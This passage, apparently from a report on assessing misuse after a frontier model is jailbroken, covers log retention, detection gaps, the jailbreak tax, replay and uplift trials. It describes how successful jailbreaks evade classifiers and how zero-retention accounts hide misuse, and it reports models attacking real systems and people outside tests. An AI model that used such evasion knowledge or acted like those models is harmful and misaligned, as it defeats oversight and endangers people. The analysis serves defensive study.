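Fable 5 was first available from 9 to 12 June, so by default Anthropic would have deleted those conversations between 9 and 12 July. An investigator who arrived on 19 July, forty days after the release, would have found only what Anthropic had kept for a specific reason, such as a safety flag, an investigation or a legal duty. The table applies the same forty-day delay to each arrangement, assuming that an attacker obtained a dangerous answer on day 0 and that nobody ordered the records to be kept.

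| Arrangement | Who holds the text | What probably remains on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day storage by the developer | The developer | Flagged conversations; unflagged ones from day 10 onward |
| 30-day storage through Amazon Bedrock or Google | The cloud provider | Much the same, but the investigator has to ask the provider |
| Zero data retention | Nobody, unless the customer made its own copy | Account, usage and billing records |
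| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Alerts without text; the conversation, if the customer still has it and will share it |
| Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | The customer | Category and severity of any alert at OpenAI; the conversation on the same two conditions |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage | OpenAI, encrypted | Category and severity of any alert; perhaps flagged text, which OpenAI's staff cannot normally read |
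| Open-weight model | The user | Nothing, unless somebody obtains the user's computer |

The default arrangement seriously biases the logs toward failed attempts. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven, so the flagged material is still there on day 40. But a jailbreak succeeds by getting past the classifiers, so an investigator might find a hundred of an attacker's failed attempts and none of the successes, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the safeguards had held.

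Customers' records could last longer than the developer's. A source told Reuters in August that Anthropic would still require customers to keep data for 30 days, while The Stack reported that customers would store it under their own retention policies. Both accounts could be true if 30 days is a minimum. A bank that keeps such records for years would still have the day-0 conversation long after Anthropic would have deleted its copy. The bank also knows its employees, so it could recognise more easily than Anthropic that a request at 3 a.m. came from a thief.

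The arrangement works badly when the attacker is the customer or the employee who handles the customer's alerts, because the flags then go to the attacker, who can delete the evidence or decline to share it. OpenAI would still see that an alert had occurred, and its type and severity.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing first, so this helps only with later conversations and cannot recover one from day 0. A better remedy for past use would be a contract that requires customers to preserve their records as soon as they receive a serious alert, much as US defence contractors must preserve evidence after a hack.

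Some information survives even under zero data retention. OpenAI's terms distinguish a customer's content from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics and billing information. System data can't show what the model answered, but a sudden rise in use on one key may reveal that the key was stolen. It may also show how many sessions the investigator can't read, which is necessary for any estimate of the missing use.

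### What developers publish about detection

If a developer knew that its monitoring caught 80% of misuse, it could estimate the total by dividing the number of cases it caught by 0.8. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement of its new system gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, the share of innocent sessions that the system flags. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* also found that neither company had published an independent audit of its system's design or the specific criteria it uses to judge activity unsafe.

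Forrester reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards redirected users to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. This trigger rate cannot be used to estimate how much misuse got past the safeguards, because it includes harmless requests they caught by mistake and excludes dangerous ones they let through. The 30% coverage of OpenAI's first log search for METR is more informative, though it applies to a search and not to routine monitoring.

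The number of flagged sessions is a poor guide to how much misuse a monitor misses. Suppose 200 of 2 million sessions involve misuse, and the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 20,180 sessions, only 180 of which involve misuse. If it caught only half the misuse, the number of missed cases would rise from 20 to 100, but the number of flagged sessions would fall only to about 20,100.

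Developers could measure their detection rates by having testers use known jailbreaks through ordinary accounts and counting how many attempts the monitoring flags. The result would somewhat overstate the real rate, since real attackers may use techniques the testers don't know.

### Estimating the accounts that nobody flagged

Investigators with two independent ways of detecting misuse can use the overlap between the cases each one finds to estimate how many both missed. This method is called capture–recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

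Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one detector looks for dangerous answers and flags 40 accounts. Another looks at account behaviour, such as payments and timing, and flags 30. Reviewers confirm that all the flagged accounts misused the model. Twelve appear on both lists, so investigators have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 accounts.

The first detector found 12 of the 30 accounts on the second list, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the accounts, its 40 finds imply a total of about 100. The statistician Douglas Chapman published a version of this calculation that corrects for a bias in small samples:

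N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of accounts each detector found, m is the number found by both, and N is the estimated total. The example gives (41 × 31) ÷ 13 − 1, or about 97 accounts, so about 39 escaped both detectors. The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12 accounts, and the usual error formula gives a 95% range of about 65 to 129.

That range accounts only for chance. The method also assumes that being on one list makes an account neither more nor less likely to be on the other, and detectors with a shared blind spot violate this assumption. For example, if 100 accounts are visible to both detectors, and one finds 40% of them while the other independently finds 30%, they will on average produce the counts above of 40, 30 and 12. If there are another 100 accounts whose users wrote in a language that neither detector handles, or had zero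 data retention, the counts and the estimate of 97 stay the same, but the true total is 200.

A partial blind spot causes a milder version of the same error. If both detectors catch clumsy attackers easily and struggle to catch careful ones, the lists overlap more than they should and the estimate comes out too low. This is likely when both detectors are AI classifiers trained on similar examples. Investigators can improve the estimate with a list from outside the developer, such as accounts that victims, police or other AI companies have reported, though even that may not help with people whom nobody has caught.

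Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one detector mostly scans code and the other mostly scans chemistry, few accounts will appear on both lists. An overlap of 2 accounts instead of 12 would raise the estimate from 97 to about 423. False positives also raise it, because both detectors are unlikely to flag the same innocent account. If reviewers cleared 10 of the first detector's accounts and 8 of the second's, none of them on both lists, the estimate would fall from 97 to 54. Reviewers therefore need to check the accounts before anyone applies the formula. Under the new privacy arrangements, only the customer's staff may be able to check them.

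### When a random sample finds nothing

Investigators can also read a random sample of stored sessions. If all n are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n on the true rate, as it does for unflagged conversations.

The rule comes from the chance that n random sessions are all clean, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if a share p of all sessions involves misuse. At 95% confidence, the largest plausible p makes this chance 5%. For small p, the chance is about e⁻ᵖⁿ, which is 5% when p × n is about 3.

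Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions out of 2 million and find no misuse. The misuse rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 2,000 sessions, though the true number may be zero.

The limit also depends on reviewers recognising misuse when they read it. If they notice only half the cases, the limit doubles to 4,000 sessions. Lowering it takes a lot of reading when misuse is rare. To get from 2,000 sessions to 20, reviewers would need to read 300,000 and find no misuse in any of them. Dividing the sessions by subject makes more sense, with a separate limit for each group. Reviewers can then read far more sessions about industrial control systems, for example, than about cooking.

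These limits apply only to sessions in the store that the reviewers sampled. Suppose another 500,000 sessions had zero data retention. Applying the same 0.1% would add 500 to the limit, but this assumes that attackers were no more common in those sessions. An attacker who knows which accounts leave no text has a reason to prefer them. The assessor should list those sessions separately, with their number and dates from the usage records, and treat misuse in them as possible until a customer's records or evidence from a victim shows more.

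## How capable was the model once jailbroken?

Once investigators have found an attacker's conversations, they still have to judge how good the model's answers were, because a jailbreak can make a model worse at the task the attacker wanted help with. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, and until recently it seemed to be a protection in itself. Experiments with test questions show roughly how large the loss is for different models. Investigators can also rerun a particular attacker's recorded requests to see what they produce, which is called replay.

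### The jailbreak tax

The tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak removes:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without the jailbreak

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and gets 60% right when jailbroken, it has lost a quarter of its accuracy, so the jailbreak tax is 25%. Because the tax compares a model only with itself, a strong model with a 25% tax may still be more accurate than a weak model that hasn't been jailbroken. Assessors should therefore look at the remaining accuracy as well as the tax.

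The loss arises because jailbreaks often disguise a request or surround it with other material, and the model may misread it or lose track of the problem. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model correctly worked out that one worker would earn 20 kilograms more cargo than another after 20 shipments. When the researchers changed the cargo to drugs, the model refused to answer. After a jailbreak, it gave a detailed explanation but applied the pay rises wrongly and arrived at 7 kilograms. Someone who did not know the right answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

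It is hard to measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's accuracy on dangerous requests, because few people can tell whether a bomb design would work. Nikolić and colleagues instead took mathematics and biology questions with known answers, made models refuse them, and then jailbroke the models. They tested eight jailbreaks on three sizes of Meta's open-weight model LLaMA 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They excluded refusals when calculating accuracy, so it measures how often the models were right when they answered.

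The most damaging technique reduced a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 91%, while others barely reduced it. How often a technique got an answer did not predict how accurate the answers were. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by up to 26%. Larger models did no better at keeping their accuracy, although the largest LLaMA model had about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest. On this evidence, defenders could hope that many jailbreaks would continue to make answers less accurate as models improved.

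### More capable models lose less

An Anthropic study from May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, largely removed that hope. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards.

The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question, such as requesting step-by-step reasoning, and kept the best result for each jailbreak and question set. No single way was best more than about 20% of the time, so testing only one would have underestimated what a persistent attacker could get.

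When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost an average of 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. The table gives each model's accuracy without a jailbreak and its average accuracy across all 28 jailbreaks.

| Question set | What it tests | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
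| WMDP Bio | Knowledge related to biological weapons | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| VCT, text only | Solving problems in virology experiments | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| CloningScenarios | Multi-step gene-cloning problems | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

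Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios. Its average loss on the other four sets is about 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, it outscored the unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, on every set.

Jailbreaks did more harm to reasoning than to recall. Averaged across the models, the jailbreak tax was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where step-by-step reasoning helps a lot, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where it hardly helps. An attacker who wants a fact may therefore lose less than one who wants a complicated plan. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only five question sets, which also differ in subject and length.

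Zhu and colleagues seem to contradict the 2025 finding that larger models did no better, but the two studies used different kinds of jailbreak. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from techniques in which another AI model reworded the request, which can change the question or remove information that even a more capable model cannot recover. None of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study worked this way. Many of them disguised the question in a code, which a more capable model is better at decoding.

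The average loss of 7.7% is also the wrong figure for most damage assessments, because most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and an attacker who obtained dangerous answers must have used one that did. The strongest attack in the study got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Other techniques that often got through reduced it by between a tenth and a third. An assessor should therefore measure the accuracy loss from the specific technique used, and assume little or no loss until then.

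The study covers only one company's models and predates Fable 5. But its conclusion is inconvenient for Anthropic, which could more easily argue that its models are safe if jailbreaks ruined their answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to ruin answers.

### Longer tasks

Attackers increasingly use models as agents that carry out many steps, and jailbreaks may reduce capability more in that setting. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to search for information and delegate work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, to about 35%. The reductions ranged from under 2% to about 76%.

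One possible reason is that small errors accumulate. Suppose an agent needs to complete 20 steps and cannot recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes the task 82% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its reliability to 97% per step, it finishes only 54% of the time, about a third less often. Zhu and colleagues suggest a mechanism like this but did not test it.

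The 40% figure could be too high, because the researchers adapted jailbreaks meant for single questions and a determined attacker might adapt them better. It could also be too low. Some of the agents were supposed to disguise all their work but left between a quarter and nearly three quarters of it in plain text, where a real monitor would probably have caught them. It would be unwise to reduce a damage estimate by 40% merely because the attacker used an agent.

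### What multiple-choice questions can show

Multiple-choice questions have definite answers, so researchers can compare thousands of results without an expert grading each one. Scores on them can show whether a jailbroken model still knows a subject and can still follow an argument, but are much weaker evidence of whether it could help someone do something dangerous.

Guessing makes the loss look smaller, because a model that cannot read the questions should still get about 25% of four-choice questions right. Subtracting that 25% from the scores raises the loss on WMDP Bio from 33% to about 47% for Haiku 4.5, but only from 2.3% to 3.2% for Opus 4.6. This widens the gap between weak and strong models. Even this correction may be too small, because the wording of the choices can give answers away. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed the WMDP Bio questions that three models could all answer from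 the choices alone, which left 868 of about 1,270.

Easy questions can also hide a loss of capability, because a model impaired by the jailbreak may still get them right. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions no longer reveal much about current models, and that recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. Assessors should choose questions hard enough that the unjailbroken model gets a fair number wrong.

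Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argue that low scores on such tests are reassuring but high scores are ambiguous. They compare WMDP to a science quiz. In ProtocolQA, models have to find mistakes that the test's designers put into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. They consider VCT more informative because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored 67.4% on the questions without images, which isn't directly comparable but is still hard to dismiss.

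No written test can show whether an attacker has the manual skill to carry out a procedure or access to a laboratory. Real attackers also have to decide what to ask, and they have no list of possible answers to choose from. Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions and assumed that the losses would be similar on harmful ones, but a model trained to refuse might answer a harmful question more vaguely, even after a jailbreak.

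### Replaying the attacker's requests

Replay avoids some of these problems because it uses the attacker's own prompts. If the log still has the answers, experts can grade them directly and use replay to check whether the attacker was lucky or could have gotten the same help at any time. If the answers are missing, replay is often the best way to estimate what they contained.

Investigators first need to recreate the original conditions. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) sets out six requirements for replaying an AI agent's decision:

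- the exact version of the model
- everything the model had in front of it, including any earlier conversation
- the settings that control how much its outputs vary
- what its monitors could see
- what it had permission to do
- enough detail to recreate its tools and surroundings

The paper then classes the replay of each decision as "possible", "degraded" or "impossible", depending on which of these the records contain. For a chatbot, the model version, the full conversation, the settings and the classifiers in use at the time matter most.

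When a long conversation is replayed, the model's answers will usually differ from the originals, so the attacker's next message may no longer make sense. Investigators can avoid this by replaying one message at a time, each preceded by the conversation as it was recorded. If earlier answers are missing, the attacker's later messages may help reconstruct them, for example where the attacker quotes an answer or complains that a step failed.

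One replay is not enough, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. In September 2026 Anthropic published a review of incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security tests. One model had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking. If the end of the original transcript had been lost, investigators relying on replay would probably have wrongly concluded that the attack continued.

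Replaying a request many times also shows what an attacker could have achieved by resending it. If 10% of replays produce a useful answer, an attacker who sent the request once probably didn't get one, but an attacker who sent it 20 times probably got at least one. They would still have had to recognise it among the failures.

Investigators can calculate the jailbreak tax for the attacker's own requests by running them, without the jailbreak, on a version of the model that does not refuse. Running them on weaker models helps establish the baseline. Each replay creates new dangerous text, so investigators should do this work somewhere as secure as where they keep the original logs.

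### Grading the answers

Experts should grade the correctness and completeness of each answer separately. Suppose 11 steps of a 12-step procedure are right and the other contains an error that ruins the result. A score of 11 out of 12 would make it look as if the attacker got nearly everything. A novice would fail without knowing why, while a specialist might notice the error immediately and correct it. Graders should therefore state who could have used the answer, so that investigators can compare this with what they know about the attacker's skill. Investigators should also mix the attacker's answers with answers from an unjailbroken model and hide which is which, so that knowing an answer came from a jailbreak doesn't influence the graders.

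Automated judges can help sort large numbers of replays, but their verdicts vary widely. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), people checked 500 answers from a small open-weight model. Only 14% of the answers that one judge had counted as successful jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 79% for another judge. Of 96 answers that both judges had labelled harmless, three were harmful. Since the judges had labelled 3.8 million answers harmless, they probably missed more harmful answers than they caught. The reviewers also counted partial and poor answers as harmful, so even their figures don't show how many answers an attacker could use.

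*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) warns that AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. It reports that judges agreed on 77.7–89.6% of pass or fail verdicts for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that human experts would probably be needed for confidence in the results. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) likewise call for a more rigorous study of how accurately their software grades laboratory instructions. They found it difficult to write marking criteria that deal properly with the order of steps and the clarity of the instructions.

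### Estimating what is missing

Replay can put limits on what an attacker obtained when the records are partial. Suppose investigators have 60 of an attacker's requests but only 20 of the answers. Experts find that 6 of these 20 are useful. The investigators replay each of the other 40 requests 20 times, with these results:

- Five requests produce a useful answer every time.
- Ten produce one about half the time.
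- Twenty-five never produce one.

The best estimate is that the attacker received about 16 useful answers. Six are confirmed, and the other 10 or so are expected among the 40 missing answers (5 + 10 × 0.5). Useful answers to the five requests that always worked are probable, and useful answers to the ten that worked half the time are possible. If all fifteen worked for the attacker, the total would be 21.

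The 25 requests that never worked are unlikely to add much. Together they produced 500 useless answers, so by the rule of three their average success rate is at most about 0.6%. The limit for any single request is much weaker, because a request with a 14% chance of success would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. If one of the 25 was for something especially dangerous, investigators should replay it many more times.

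They should also replay the 20 requests whose answers survive. If those replays give an average of 12 useful answers but the attacker received 6, replaying probably overstates how many useful answers the attacker received, perhaps because the old classifiers are not working as they did. The estimate for the missing answers would then be too high as well.

This method works only for requests that somebody recorded. If nobody saved a session's text, investigators can test only what the model could have provided.

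### When replay fails

The most basic obstacle is that the model the attacker used may no longer be available. Developers update and retire models, and a company may keep the same product name while changing the model behind it. For this reason, *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording AI agents, treats running a prompt again a month later as "a new experiment". A newer version might give better answers than the attacker received, or refuse requests that the old one answered, so testing it could overstate or understate what the attacker's model could do.

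Sessions that depended on outside systems are also hard to replay. An agent might have searched the web, read a company's files or tested code on a victim's computer, and all of these may have changed since. Investigators can instead give the model the saved results of its original searches and commands, which *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls "mock" replay. This works well as long as the model takes the same actions as before. If it tries a different command, there is no saved result, and investigators must stop the replay or invent one. *Diviner* (2026) describes similar limits for engineers who use replay to study computer failures. They use it to compare versions of their system and don't expect it to recreate an incident exactly.

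Investigators cannot repeat an attack on a real victim, so they may have to simulate the target. The UK AI Security Institute did this after Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside one of its tests in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident. In the replications this was true, which makes it harder to infer how the model would behave towards real people. A simulated target may also be easier or harder to break into than the real one. An agent that breaks into a copy of a hospital's network can exploit the flaws the investigators reproduced, but only the hospital's own records can show whether it got into the real network.

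## What could the attackers have done without it?

Even an excellent answer from a jailbroken model adds little if the attacker could have gotten the same help elsewhere. To put a number on uplift, let p₁ be the attacker's chance of success with the jailbroken model and p₀ the chance at baseline:

uplift = p₁ − p₀

Nobody can observe the same attack's chance of success both with and without the model, because the attacker either used it or did not. Researchers compare groups of people who have a model with groups who don't. An assessor then has to judge how closely those people, models and tasks match the real case.

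### Ways to measure uplift

The difference in the chance of success is a suitable measure of uplift for a single attempt at a clear goal, such as breaking into a particular network. Researchers often report a ratio instead, which can make a small gain sound large. Going from 0.1% to 0.5% is a fivefold increase but adds only 0.4 percentage points, while going from 40% to 80% is a twofold increase that adds 40 points. An assessor who reads that a model made success "five times as likely" therefore needs to know the starting figure.

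Other measures pick up gains that the chance of success misses:

- **Time saved** matters when the attacker would have succeeded eventually. A head start of three months can be decisive if the victim was going to repair the flaw in two.
- **Cost saved** covers money, computing and the wages of skilled people.
- **Quality reached** is how good the result was, for example how much of a network the attacker controlled or how experts rated an attack plan.

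These measures can conflict. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of using two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker who jailbroke Opus 4.6 for tasks like these would have paid more than with GLM-5.2 for the same chance of success.

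*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main technical term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity estimated or the direction of the effect. The word is too well established to abandon, but an assessment that gives a figure for uplift should also state the measure and the baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

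*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as a determined user's gain relative to open documents, search engines and ordinary software. Attackers in 2026 also had a choice of AI models, and including these can change the answer completely. Suppose an attacker has an 8% chance of success with the jailbroken model. With invented figures, the uplift might look like this:

| What the attacker would otherwise have used | p₀ | Uplift |
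|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 1% | 7 points |
| A search engine and specialist hacking tools | 3% | 5 points |
| The same, plus a weaker commercial model | 4% | 4 points |
| The same, plus the best open-weight model | 5% | 3 points |
| The same, plus a rival's frontier model, also jailbroken | 8% | 0 points |

A critic of the developer could quote the first row and the developer could quote the last, and either might be right, depending on the attacker. A beginner who knew of only one AI model might have fallen back on a search engine, while a professional group probably had several models running already. The logs may help show which tools the attacker had, for example if the attacker pasted in another model's answer or complained that another model had refused. If they don't, the assessor can give two figures, one based on what this attacker would probably have used and one based on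 the best tools anyone could have used.

The last row also requires that the attacker could have jailbroken the rival's model. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 was easy to jailbreak but GPT-5.6 Sol was not. If jailbreaking the alternative would have taken weeks of skilled work, p₀ should be lower to reflect the chance that the attacker would have given up.

Open-weight models are the easiest part of the baseline to test, because investigators can run the attacker's requests on them. In mid-2026, UK AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was wider on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on individual hacking problems, but in a simulated attack on a company network it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5.

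A newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, narrowed the gap but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the same simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never produced an attack that let it run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison is close to the one an assessor needs, except that a jailbreak may reduce a model's accuracy.

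The baseline depends as much on the date as on the choice of model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, so it belongs in the baseline for somebody who obtained a saved copy of the answers in August, but not for anyone who misused Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June.

### Trials in biology

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the model, so researchers can separate its contribution from everything else that affects success. Those who assessed China's nuclear espionage in 1999 had no comparison group and could not separate the contribution of espionage from that of other factors.

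*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks modeled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, as if someone had already bypassed them.

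The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result does not show that the uplift was zero. The interval includes both a three-quarters cut in the success rate and a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were only nine successes in total, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

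Other results hint at a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned test, but the upper end of the range still makes a very large gain for novices with those models unlikely.

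Results on written tasks were different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered without AI, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study had 57 participants, ten of whom did all the non-programming tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. The UK AI Security Institute also found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s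 AISI finds*.

The gap between written and laboratory results exists partly because text is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the cloning task, the models also often gave wrong answers that novices could not easily recognise. An assessor who has only the attacker's conversations should therefore be cautious about inferring that someone who could write a good plan could also carry it out.

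*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of planning. Researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a pre-release model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts rated the plans without knowing how each had been written.

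The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and raised a rating by at least a tenth of its scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet the experts judged that between 19% (biology) and 69% (chemistry) of the model-assisted plans in each domain contained expert-level instruction. The presence of such instruction was therefore a poor guide to uplift, because the other participants got much of the same benefit from a search engine.

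"No material uplift" also means only that any uplift stayed below a threshold. For example, the model helped participants revise the practical side of their chemical plans, but this did not count as material uplift because new plans did not improve in the same way. Amazon added safeguards for the radiological domain and reports that the model then no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Trials in cybersecurity

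*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND, a research organisation, ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. All 157 participants were asked to complete three simulated attacks, and half were given AI models from 2025. Hardly anyone finished the harder two attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. The estimated increases in completed attacks were generally not statistically significant.

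Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they cover only the people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, the comparison would understate the time it saved.

Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak would have lost less time, so the trial probably understates how much the same models could have helped if jailbroken.

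The newest trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. The researchers recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience and randomly gave one in each pair an AI coding agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester then spent eight hours attacking an identical simulated network.

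Testers with AI averaged 66 points for the weaknesses they found, compared with 27 for those without. The tester with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI (65%) got into the internal network, as did three of the 20 without (15%). That is an uplift of 50 percentage points, but the groups are small, and a standard calculation that ignores the pairing gives a 95% range of about 20 to 70.

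The agent scored 76 points on its own but never got into the internal network. People working with AI often got further than people or AI did alone, but the best individual score came from a tester who worked without AI.

Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek's model partly because it seldom refuses such work. An attacker could probably have gotten much of the same help without a jailbreak. Much of that 50-point gain would therefore belong in the baseline when assessing a jailbroken frontier model.

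### From the trials to a real attacker

The 2025 laboratory trial provides little evidence about how much a jailbroken model from late 2026 would help an experienced group, so it would do little to support a developer's claim that AI gave such a group no significant help. The trial's participants were novices, and one likely reason they gained so little is that they could not tell good answers from bad ones or ask useful follow-up questions. A specialist can do both. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

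The models have also changed. UK AISI says that two of the April 2026 releases brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. RAND's companion report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), argues that realistic tests now need people defending the network, because AI has become too capable for the simpler settings.

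Skilled groups may not always gain more. They have less room to improve because their chance of success is already high, and RAND's estimates were larger for novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that states and other well-equipped groups may gain less in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter more because they have the specialists and laboratories to use it. The biology trials above can't test this because experienced biologists took part only as graders or as a comparison group without AI.

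The control groups create an error in the other direction. In all five studies, people working without the tested AI were not supposed to use any other AI model. The results therefore show what AI adds to the internet and ordinary tools, and will overstate what a jailbreak added for an attacker who already had a good open-weight model. Using novices and older models may understate the gain, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

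A developer could run a small trial that fits the case better. It could recruit people with roughly the attacker's skills, give half of them a replica of the jailbroken model and the other half the best open-weight model available at the time of the attack, and set them a harmless task with the same bottleneck as the attack. With 20 people the confidence interval would be wide, but the trial would estimate how much more the jailbroken model helps people with those skills than the open-weight model does.

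### Would the attack have succeeded anyway?

After a successful attack, victims and officials usually want to know whether it would have succeeded without the jailbreak. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) analyses a quantity that answers this directly, the probability of necessity (PN). PN is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a possible cause, given that both happened. Uplift doesn't answer the question directly, because it describes the chances before anyone knew the outcome.

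Take the fourth row of the table above, in which the attacker would otherwise have used the best open-weight model. There p₀ is 0.05 and p₁ is 0.08, so the uplift is 0.03. When p₁ is at least as large as p₀, and under an assumption explained below, Tian and Pearl's bounds are:

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

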